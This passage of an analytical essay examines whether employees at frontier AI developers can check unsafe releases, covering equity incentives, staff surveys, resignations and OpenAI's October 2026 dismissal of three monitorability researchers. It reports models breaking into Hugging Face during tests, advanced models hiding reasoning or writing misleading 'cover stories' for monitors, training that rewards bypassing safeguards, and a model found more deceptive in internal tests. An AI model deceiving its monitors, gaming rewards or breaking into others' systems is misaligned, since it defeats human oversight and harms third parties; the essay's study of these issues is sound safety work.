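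Some employees could lose their jobs and keep most of their wealth, such as someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 and has received few new grants. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had already vested. These figures exclude restricted stock units, so the unvested share of all staff equity may well be larger.

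Like the executive in the previous section, the founders would lose far more money from a fall in the share price than from being dismissed. Each holds at least 230 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), so a 5% fall from the price on 24 November would cost each of them more than $900 million on paper. By comparison, Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025 was about $18 million. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, less than 2% of their holding. Even if they take safety seriously, a delay that investors disliked would cost them far more than it would cost Maya.

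### Whether cashing out frees people to speak

Someone who has sold enough shares to live on may worry less about being fired, in which case tender offers and listings should make staff bolder. Maya's $479,000 would pay her bills for several years, and an employee with ten times as many options could have retired on that day's proceeds.

Anthropic's listing will produce many such people, but not all at once. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell up to another 35% once the company reports its 2026 results. Most remaining restrictions end by 17 May 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* noted that it was unclear how many employees had sold shares on the first day.

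After these early windows, most employees must sell through a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many of its staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. This delay matters because, as the previous section noted, shares encourage caution only if their owner can't sell before an accident. An employee who learned of a serious fault a week before launch could not arrange a new sale in time, although sales she had already scheduled might still go ahead. The rule may also make staff more likely to see hazards, because Anthropic wants it to let executives share sensitive information with them without worrying about insider trading.

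Selling shares may not make employees more likely to speak out. After her sale, Maya still has 95% of her options and could still lose the same $4 million. Employees who do become financially independent can also leave, and a safety team that lost its richest members would lose many of its most experienced ones. Employees don't need to be wealthy to speak out, either. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned, while many of his wealthier colleagues presumably signed their exit contracts.

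### Shares pledged to charity

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for donating equity, according to Canelakes. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter and receive one share for each. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95.

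Employees who pledge shares to charity may still want the share price to rise, even though they won't gain personally from those shares, because the charities receive shares rather than a fixed sum. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that many staff cannot sell or give away most of their equity until spring 2027. Until then, the value of their pledges rises and falls with the company's.

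Suppose Maya pledges half of her vested options, which would be 25,000 shares once exercised. Anthropic adds 75,000, so her charities will get 100,000 shares. If a delay lowers the price by 5%, she loses about $287,000 on the shares she is keeping, compared with $389,000 without the pledge, and her charities lose about $410,000. If she cares about their money as much as her own, she would count the delay as a loss of nearly $700,000, so the pledge has given her more reason to want a high share price. It may also have made that reason easier to act on, because many people who would be ashamed to keep quiet about a fault to buy a bigger house could see it as responsible to keep quiet so that a malaria charity gets its money.

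Dismissal would also become more costly. If Maya were dismissed, she could no longer pledge half of her unvested options as they vested. Her charities would then miss out on another 100,000 shares, worth about $8 million, if the match continued on the same terms.

Anthropic's own giving also depends on the share price. It has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. According to TechCrunch, the baseline is the offer price, so the board could first do so at about $124.50 a share. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, though the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price. Less than a month later,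 the Associated Press used the offer price and valued the same pledge at $112 billion.

However, people who give away half their fortune may care more than most about harm to strangers. If Maya believes a fault could kill thousands, a few hundred thousand dollars for her charities will not change her mind. The pledge is more likely to matter when the danger is uncertain and the cost of delay is easy to calculate.

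### What people did because of the money

Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few employees had left Anthropic and that staff understood the opportunity they might give up by leaving. Employees who stay can still object. They may also have stayed because they enjoy the work or think Anthropic handles the risks better than its rivals would.

Contracts and filings show what employees own, when they can sell it and what the company could take away. They cannot show that an evaluator dropped an objection because of her shares. She might not know it herself, because the money could have made the evidence look weaker to her. OpenAI's exit agreements come closest to such evidence, because the company explicitly let departing employees keep their own equity in return for silence. But some who signed may have had serious criticisms and others none, and the signed agreements don't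 show which.

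## What staff say in surveys, interviews and testimony

Dozens of employees have told journalists, researchers and campaigners what worries them about the models they build, and some have explained why they or their colleagues keep quiet. Because nearly all of them chose to take part, their accounts are better evidence of how concerns start and spread than of how many employees share them.

### How private worry became public

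After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. The New York Times interviewed a dozen employees for an article carried by The Irish Times, and nine described the meetings. Many who attended agreed that companies were building AI too fast. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said in August that the break-in had started a wider change in how developers thought about safety, and that there was "a lot of real concern internally".

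Some employees may have become worried earlier, because of what they saw in tests. Andrew Curran, a commentator who knows people at several developers, wrote that their attitudes began to shift in June as internal models became more capable and persistent. His account is secondhand, but OpenAI's own early warning signs date from about the same time. Reorganizations can also cause concern, though staff said less about them in 2026. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* cites reports suggesting that Meta's layoffs in October 2025 fell heavily on people who review projects for risks.

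Employees mostly discussed their worries among themselves until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He said his worry had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until it "kind of snapped". Six of the dozen employees who spoke to The New York Times said staff were now urging top executives to pause development. Others spoke publicly under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

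This looks like one of Kuran's cascades, except that these employees already knew many of their colleagues agreed, because they had been saying so in group chats. Coxon made them more willing to say it in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had previously been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist".

Employees outside AI give similar reasons for silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about concerns they had kept from their bosses, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for example as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. The sample was small, and the study did not examine decisions about whether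 to report a dangerous AI model. Still, the result suggests that protecting an evaluator's job and shares would not be enough to make her speak up, because she might still fear that colleagues would see her as an alarmist.

### What sources told Axios in November

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources had told her about the debates inside the companies.

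One of their worries was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. A more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, and if bypassing a safeguard raises its score, the training rewards the bypass.

Their other worry was monitorability, or how well humans can detect a model's misbehavior by reading its written reasoning. Developers have relied on models writing out their steps before acting, so that a monitor can catch a plan to break the rules. Sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The two problems are worse together, because a model that has learned to cheat is more dangerous if nobody can see it planning to.

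Some sources thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might delay its work despite the cost. The spokesperson added that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

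Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* pointed out that Axios named none of these employees and included no response from executives to that charge, although Anthropic's remark about cost comes close to one.

It is unclear how many of the sources were employees. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) described them as "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees", but Mills wrote that some of her sources were outside the companies. Even two dozen employees would be a tiny fraction of the more than 9,000 people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. If only 1% of them thought their company's models were too dangerous to release, that would be more than 90 people, over three times as many as Axios relied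 on for its story. The reported test results matter more than the number of sources, because a model that hides its reasoning is a problem even if only one employee has noticed.

Anonymous employees may have reasons to exaggerate. Safety researchers are more important when models look dangerous, and a company sounds impressive when its product is "too powerful to release". But Anthropic staff had a financial reason to keep quiet that week, because the company had gone public five days earlier and most of their shares were still locked up. According to IBTimes UK, the price fell below the offer price in premarket trading on the day the story appeared. The story may not have caused the fall, but anyone at Anthropic who spoke to Axios risked lowering the value of their own shares.

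### Whether executives share the worry

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But Sam Marks, who has worked on safety research at Anthropic, said in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026).

Both could be right if he was thinking of senior researchers and they were thinking of the people who set launch dates. Or executives may be worried and go ahead anyway. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The New York Times reported that companies also feared that agreeing among themselves to pause could break antitrust law, and that Chinese start-ups might overtake them if they slowed down. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended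 the meeting.

If executives underestimate the danger, employees can help by bringing them better evidence. If executives already agree about the danger but feel unable to stop alone, more evidence will change little, and staff would do better to press for rules that bind every company.

### The Palisade interviews

Some staff have voiced their concerns by name and on camera. In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

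These numbers do not represent the views of staff in general, as Palisade acknowledges. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Palisade found people through its own contacts and that those who agreed to be interviewed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams were over-represented. Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

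The interviews are useful mainly for the reasons people gave for staying or leaving. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both men take the danger seriously, but Nanda thinks he can do more about it from inside. As his case shows, employees can stay at a developer without being comfortable with its conduct.

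Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI developer pays her. Irving told Reuters that the companies overstate how far the race is a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. He disagrees with executives who say that a pause by one company would achieve little. His view also conflicts with the race model, in which a company that is careful mostly just lets a careless one win.

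According to a summary by Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews people in AI circles off the record, met one who thought superintelligent AI systems deserved a future more than humans did. Sun did not think most people in those circles shared this view. But someone who holds it would have no reason to report some of the dangers that most of their colleagues fear.

### Whether staff know and trust internal channels

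The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Berlin, has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers about how they would report a concern. It also ran an anonymous survey. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in 2025 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

- About half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
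- 55% did not know about the reporting policy that their company claimed to have, or where to find it.
- More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Most respondents had received no training on how to report a concern. At one company, staff were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. Some thought their only option in a serious case was to go to a journalist.

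Getting staff to trust a policy would be harder than telling them it exists, which companies could easily do. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for developers to publish their policies, one employee said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". One former insider said managers automatically found out who had attended training on internal reporting. If that is true, an employee draws attention to herself just by going to the training to learn her options. Subtle consequences are hard to prove, so a law against retaliation may do little to reassure someone who expects to lose interesting projects rather than her job.

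AIWI sent survey links through its own network and invited responses publicly. Koch gave percentages without the number of respondents, so 55% could mean 11 people out of 20 or 110 out of 200. People who answer a survey about whistleblowing have probably thought about it more than their colleagues, so the typical employee probably knows even less about the channels. But they may also have had worse experiences, in which case the survey would overstate distrust. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it has an interest in finding that staff don't know about them. The results may also be out of date. OpenAI was the only major developer with a public policy at the time, but Anthropic was preparing to publish its own in late 2025, according to Transformer.

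Koch also gave an example of something only staff can know. He said that at least one frontier developer's monitoring system was broken for three or four weeks after a major release. He didn't name the company, so nobody outside can check the claim.

### The lack of a representative survey

There appears to be no representative survey of frontier developers' staff on safety. The closest large survey covers AI researchers in general. AI Impacts, a research group, ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Smartmania, 1,489 people responded, about a tenth of those contacted. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10%, and the average was 18%. People who did not respond may be less worried than those who did.

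For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities in August and September 2025 about the use of AI to automate AI research. Twenty named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. More than a year after the interviews, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating doing so. Academics were more skeptical than company staff that AI progress would become explosive. Company staff may know more about what the models can do, or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to join these companies.

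Developers collect some answers from their own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. A company that measures productivity in this way could also ask employees whether they think the model is safe, and publish the answers.

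Outsiders find this harder because they have no staff list from which to draw a random sample. Employees may also be reluctant to prove who they are. AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at six developers that doesn't require them to name their employer. To screen out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, but it still depends on volunteers. Some companies may not welcome such research. Koch told Transformer that one developer had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, which included asking employees whether they supported internal reporting channels.

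### Whether speaking up changed anything

Employees can say whether they saw a hazard and whether they told anyone, so their testimony bears mainly on the first two conditions for a staff check. They can sometimes say whether a concern reached someone with the power to act, which is part of the third condition. They are less likely to know whether the concern changed a decision, because few of them attend the meetings where executives decide.

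Press accounts may also make internal channels look worse than they are. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's article that they usually turn to the media as a last resort, after raising a concern informally and then trying an official channel. Employees whose managers fix the problem have no reason to call a reporter, so the successes of a staff check would be much less visible than its failures.

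Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI staff said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, who are scarce.

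OpenAI disputed how much influence staff had. A spokesperson called internal debate "a good thing" but said the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drives its policy positions. Other sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to a growing political backlash, so they might have changed course without any pressure from staff. These decisions also concerned politics rather than models. The delay that Anthropic described to Mills is closer to what a staff check would have to achieve, because it held up the training of a model. However, the company gave security as the reason, and it is unclear whether any staff had asked for the delay.

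## Cases of individuals who raised concerns, resigned or were dismissed

Some employees who left AI companies have explained why under their own names. Their cases let readers trace a concern from the person who had it to the decision it was about. The main questions in each case are what the employee knew, whom they told first, what they lost by speaking up, how the company responded and what changed. Few cases have answers to all five, and the employee and the company often give different ones.

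### Two departures from OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to study how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, so he could see what happened to safety research when it competed with products for resources. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had come second to "shiny products", according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. He may have risked a lot by posting this, because at the start of that month OpenAI's exit contracts still threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they criticized the company.

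OpenAI disbanded the team. Less than two weeks later it announced a board safety committee that included Altman, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024). It also put co-founder John Schulman in charge of future safety work. Schulman left for Anthropic that August but said a lack of support for safety research was not the reason. OpenAI had changed who was responsible for safety, but it is unclear whether the remaining researchers got more of the computing power they had been promised.

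OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team, a month before Leike left. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him. The main official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers six months earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

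Other employees had the same worry. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays an NDTV report, based on five sources, that staff warned managers and the board about poor internal security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some thought management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. In August 2026, according to one of the sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work. The Hugging Face break-in, only weeks earlier, is a likelier cause than Aschenbrenner's memo, which was more than two years old.

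### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards for its models. In a resignation letter he posted on X, he warned that the world was "in peril" from AI and other crises, and wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. His colleagues may have known what he meant, but he didn't name a decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong, so the letter gave the company nothing specific to answer or change.

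Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week and was much more specific. OpenAI had begun to test advertisements in ChatGPT, and she argued in The New York Times that this would give the company a growing incentive to manipulate users who had told the chatbot their most private thoughts. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it went ahead with the test. Anyone could have made Hitzig's argument, because OpenAI had already announced the policy, but her time at the company made it more credible.

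### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees, whose names are not public, warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that this account comes from an October letter to Altman in which twenty House Democrats cited The New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

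If the account is right, staff saw a hazard and warned people who could act, but the decision did not change. That is a worse failure than the one on 27 June, when the staff on call saw the alert and misjudged it. Nobody has reported whether the two employees faced any consequences for giving the warning.

OpenAI has since produced some evidence that they were right. On 29 October it said that it had run its new monitoring tools on records of the incident and that the tools flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This probably overstates how well they would have worked at the time, because engineers who design a monitor after an attack know what to look for. But with a margin of more than 30 hours, even a cruder monitor might have given staff time to stop the test.

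### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention than any of these cases, although public information about another company prompted it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its report in late August. Coxon called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal. He resigned days later. He mainly warned that AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

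Amodei and Altman both endorsed "pacing" AI research soon afterwards. On 12 September Altman also said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. thezvi credits Coxon with making the decisive difference. He may have, but METR's report and the "Pacing the Frontier" petition were already pushing executives the same way, so his effect cannot be isolated.

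### David Robinson and the argument about culture

David Robinson was the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, so he knew what its evaluators had found. He oversaw the reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's current safety framework. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

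Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. In an NPR interview, published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this had worked well for chatbots. But it relies on failures to reveal what needs fixing, and a failure does more damage when the system is an agent that can break into other companies' computers. He wanted AI developers to work more like airports and nuclear plants, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other checks will catch it. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

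Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's rules, argued that the industry needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. A framework can require a test before launch, but it can't easily specify how hard an evaluator should look or how an executive should interpret an ambiguous result. In Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson described a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". In such a culture, people could follow every rule and still interpret each doubtful result in favor of launching. thezvi went further, arguing that no rules can withstand people determined to game them.

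Robinson still thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, and he told WBOI that governments could make redundancy an expectation. Outside pressure makes sense, because outsiders can't easily check a company's claim to have a good safety culture, whereas an employee can point to a broken rule. Robinson also thought that culture would not be enough for more capable models, because researchers don't yet know how to make a model behave well when nobody is watching.

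Some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him. Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's chief futurist when the company disbanded the team he led (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*), called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". He wrote that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

The sharpest disagreement was over iterative deployment, an idea that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that it had been "a massive success", and that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry would have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that he objected to releasing models with flaws the company already knew about, which speeds up shipping without teaching anyone much. He had no objection to getting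 real-world experience. Roon's defense applies only to flaws that a company could not have found before release.

OpenAI officially replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. On 28 September, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on alignment and was more deceptive in internal tests, according to Voice of Sikkim. A bad result from ordinary testing had stopped the launch, and nobody had needed to resign. However, OpenAI made that decision after a summer of break-ins, with politicians and reporters watching, and might have decided differently a year earlier.

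It is unclear how hard Robinson pressed for change inside OpenAI. He said he should have stayed and fought for it, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. There is no sign that OpenAI changed any particular practice because he left, and the company lost someone who wrote its safety reports.

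### The dismissals of October 2026

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been arguing for more caution, inside the company and in public. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, but they say this was a pretext.

#### What they had been doing

All three worked on preserving monitorability. Korbak and Balesni had co-led an influential 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a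 link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy. If his account is accurate, he tried internal channels first and got unusually far with them.

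Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had coined the term "pacing" and signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

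On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times reports that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

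#### The public exchange

OpenAI's first statement, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October, did not name anyone. The company said it had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and nobody for raising safety concerns. The same day, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who complained that Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe".

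On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source, and said they had talked to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the firings as an excuse to drop them.
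2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models.
3. It should keep supporting open dialogue between its own safety researchers and those outside.

They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody would have to guess.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies". It also said the company could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

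The three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. The table shows what the company told them, according to their accounts in KJZZ and Hindustan Times.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason for the firings |
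| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He had permission and never shared company secrets | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked to lose the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The company had no problem with the access itself |

#### What is in dispute

Both sides agree that the three had been openly critical and that OpenAI fired them after a leak investigation. Nobody seems to deny that some of them used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company, whether the three had permission for what they did, and whether OpenAI would have fired less critical employees for the same conduct.

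OpenAI says the three broke its policies, while they say they acted "within the working norms of the time". Both could be true, because staff at many companies routinely do things that the written policy forbids, and managers don't object until they have a reason to. Korbak said disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If half of OpenAI's researchers use them to talk to outsiders, the company could have found a genuine violation by any of them it chose to investigate.

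OpenAI had reason to protect its model designs, which could be very valuable to a rival, and it had just suffered a leak that seemed to concern one. Anthropic lets its staff share most information with METR but makes an exception for model designs because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI has also tolerated plenty of criticism. Wang counted 1,386 signatures on the pacing petition, which she guessed was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, and there is no report of OpenAI firing anyone simply for signing. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

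But the company's account of Wang's case is hard to follow. If it had no problem with her access to the inbox, it must have objected to something she did with that access, and it hasn't said what. thezvi accepts that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons to say little about why it fired someone. Those reasons explain why OpenAI might not tell the public, but not why it would not tell the three in writing.

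Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- The investigation's findings would show whether OpenAI had found any confidential information in the wrong hands, or had only found unapproved messages.
- A record of the permission Balesni says he received would show whether his contact with Greenblatt was within bounds.
- The email system's logs would show how often Wang opened the executive's messages, and when she reported it.
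- Records of how OpenAI treated the other employees it investigated could reveal its motive. If outspoken critics who had followed the rules kept their jobs, that would support the company. If quieter colleagues had used Signal in the same way and kept theirs, that would support the three.

Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, but the chats that might have supported his denial were deleted as a security precaution and may be unrecoverable. The researchers may therefore have lost their best defense.

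#### What happened afterwards

The three lost their jobs and, presumably, their unvested equity. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI only after their 2025 paper, so most of their shares had probably not vested. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

Employees could have this fear even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because the company has not told them what got the three fired. If it had said that Korbak sent a particular file to a particular person, they could avoid doing that and keep criticizing. Without such details, they may avoid everything the three were known for. OpenAI may have been vague to protect itself. As thezvi notes, it looked worse in 2024 because Aschenbrenner could say exactly what it had told him.

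On 29 October the twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise that he would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, which asked for details such as what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and they requested answers by 13 November. Their letter can't compel a reply, and none appears to be public. There is also no public sign that the three have sued or complained to an agency. Whether the law would protect them depends partly on what they disclosed and to whom.

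OpenAI has partly met their first request. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is one of them, so Balesni's fear that the company would use the firings to cut METR off has not come true. Another, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

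Under its terms, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells an assessor about a dangerous shortcut, the public report may therefore leave it out. Apollo is still allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and it can use the engineer's tip to guide its own search.

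The outcome of the other two requests is less clear. OpenAI's research leaders say that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. That is reasonable, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others. On the request for open dialogue, thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whatever it intended. Better evidence would be a clear rule that let staff talk to outside researchers, and a critic who used it and kept her job.

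### Why cases give no success rate

A single case can prove that a channel failed or that an employee was harmed. If the reports are accurate, the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in show that executives can hear a well-founded concern and carry on anyway. Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs, whatever the reason. But such cases can't show how often staff concerns succeed, however many there are, because the press rarely reports concerns that were resolved quietly.

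Suppose ten concerns have failed publicly. Internal channels work half the time if staff quietly settled another ten, and 95% of the time if they settled 190, but the public record would look the same in both cases. Some failures are also invisible, such as when an employee takes her concern to a manager, accepts a poor answer and goes back to work. The channels could therefore work either more or less often than the public cases suggest.

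Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic. He argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that dissent by staff, together with journalism and advocacy, has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing talent. Both reasons are plausible, but he can only point to visible victories and can't count the objections that came to nothing. The companies could count them, and could publish how many safety concerns their staff raised each year and how many changed a decision, without naming anyone who raised them.

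## Cases of collective action by staff

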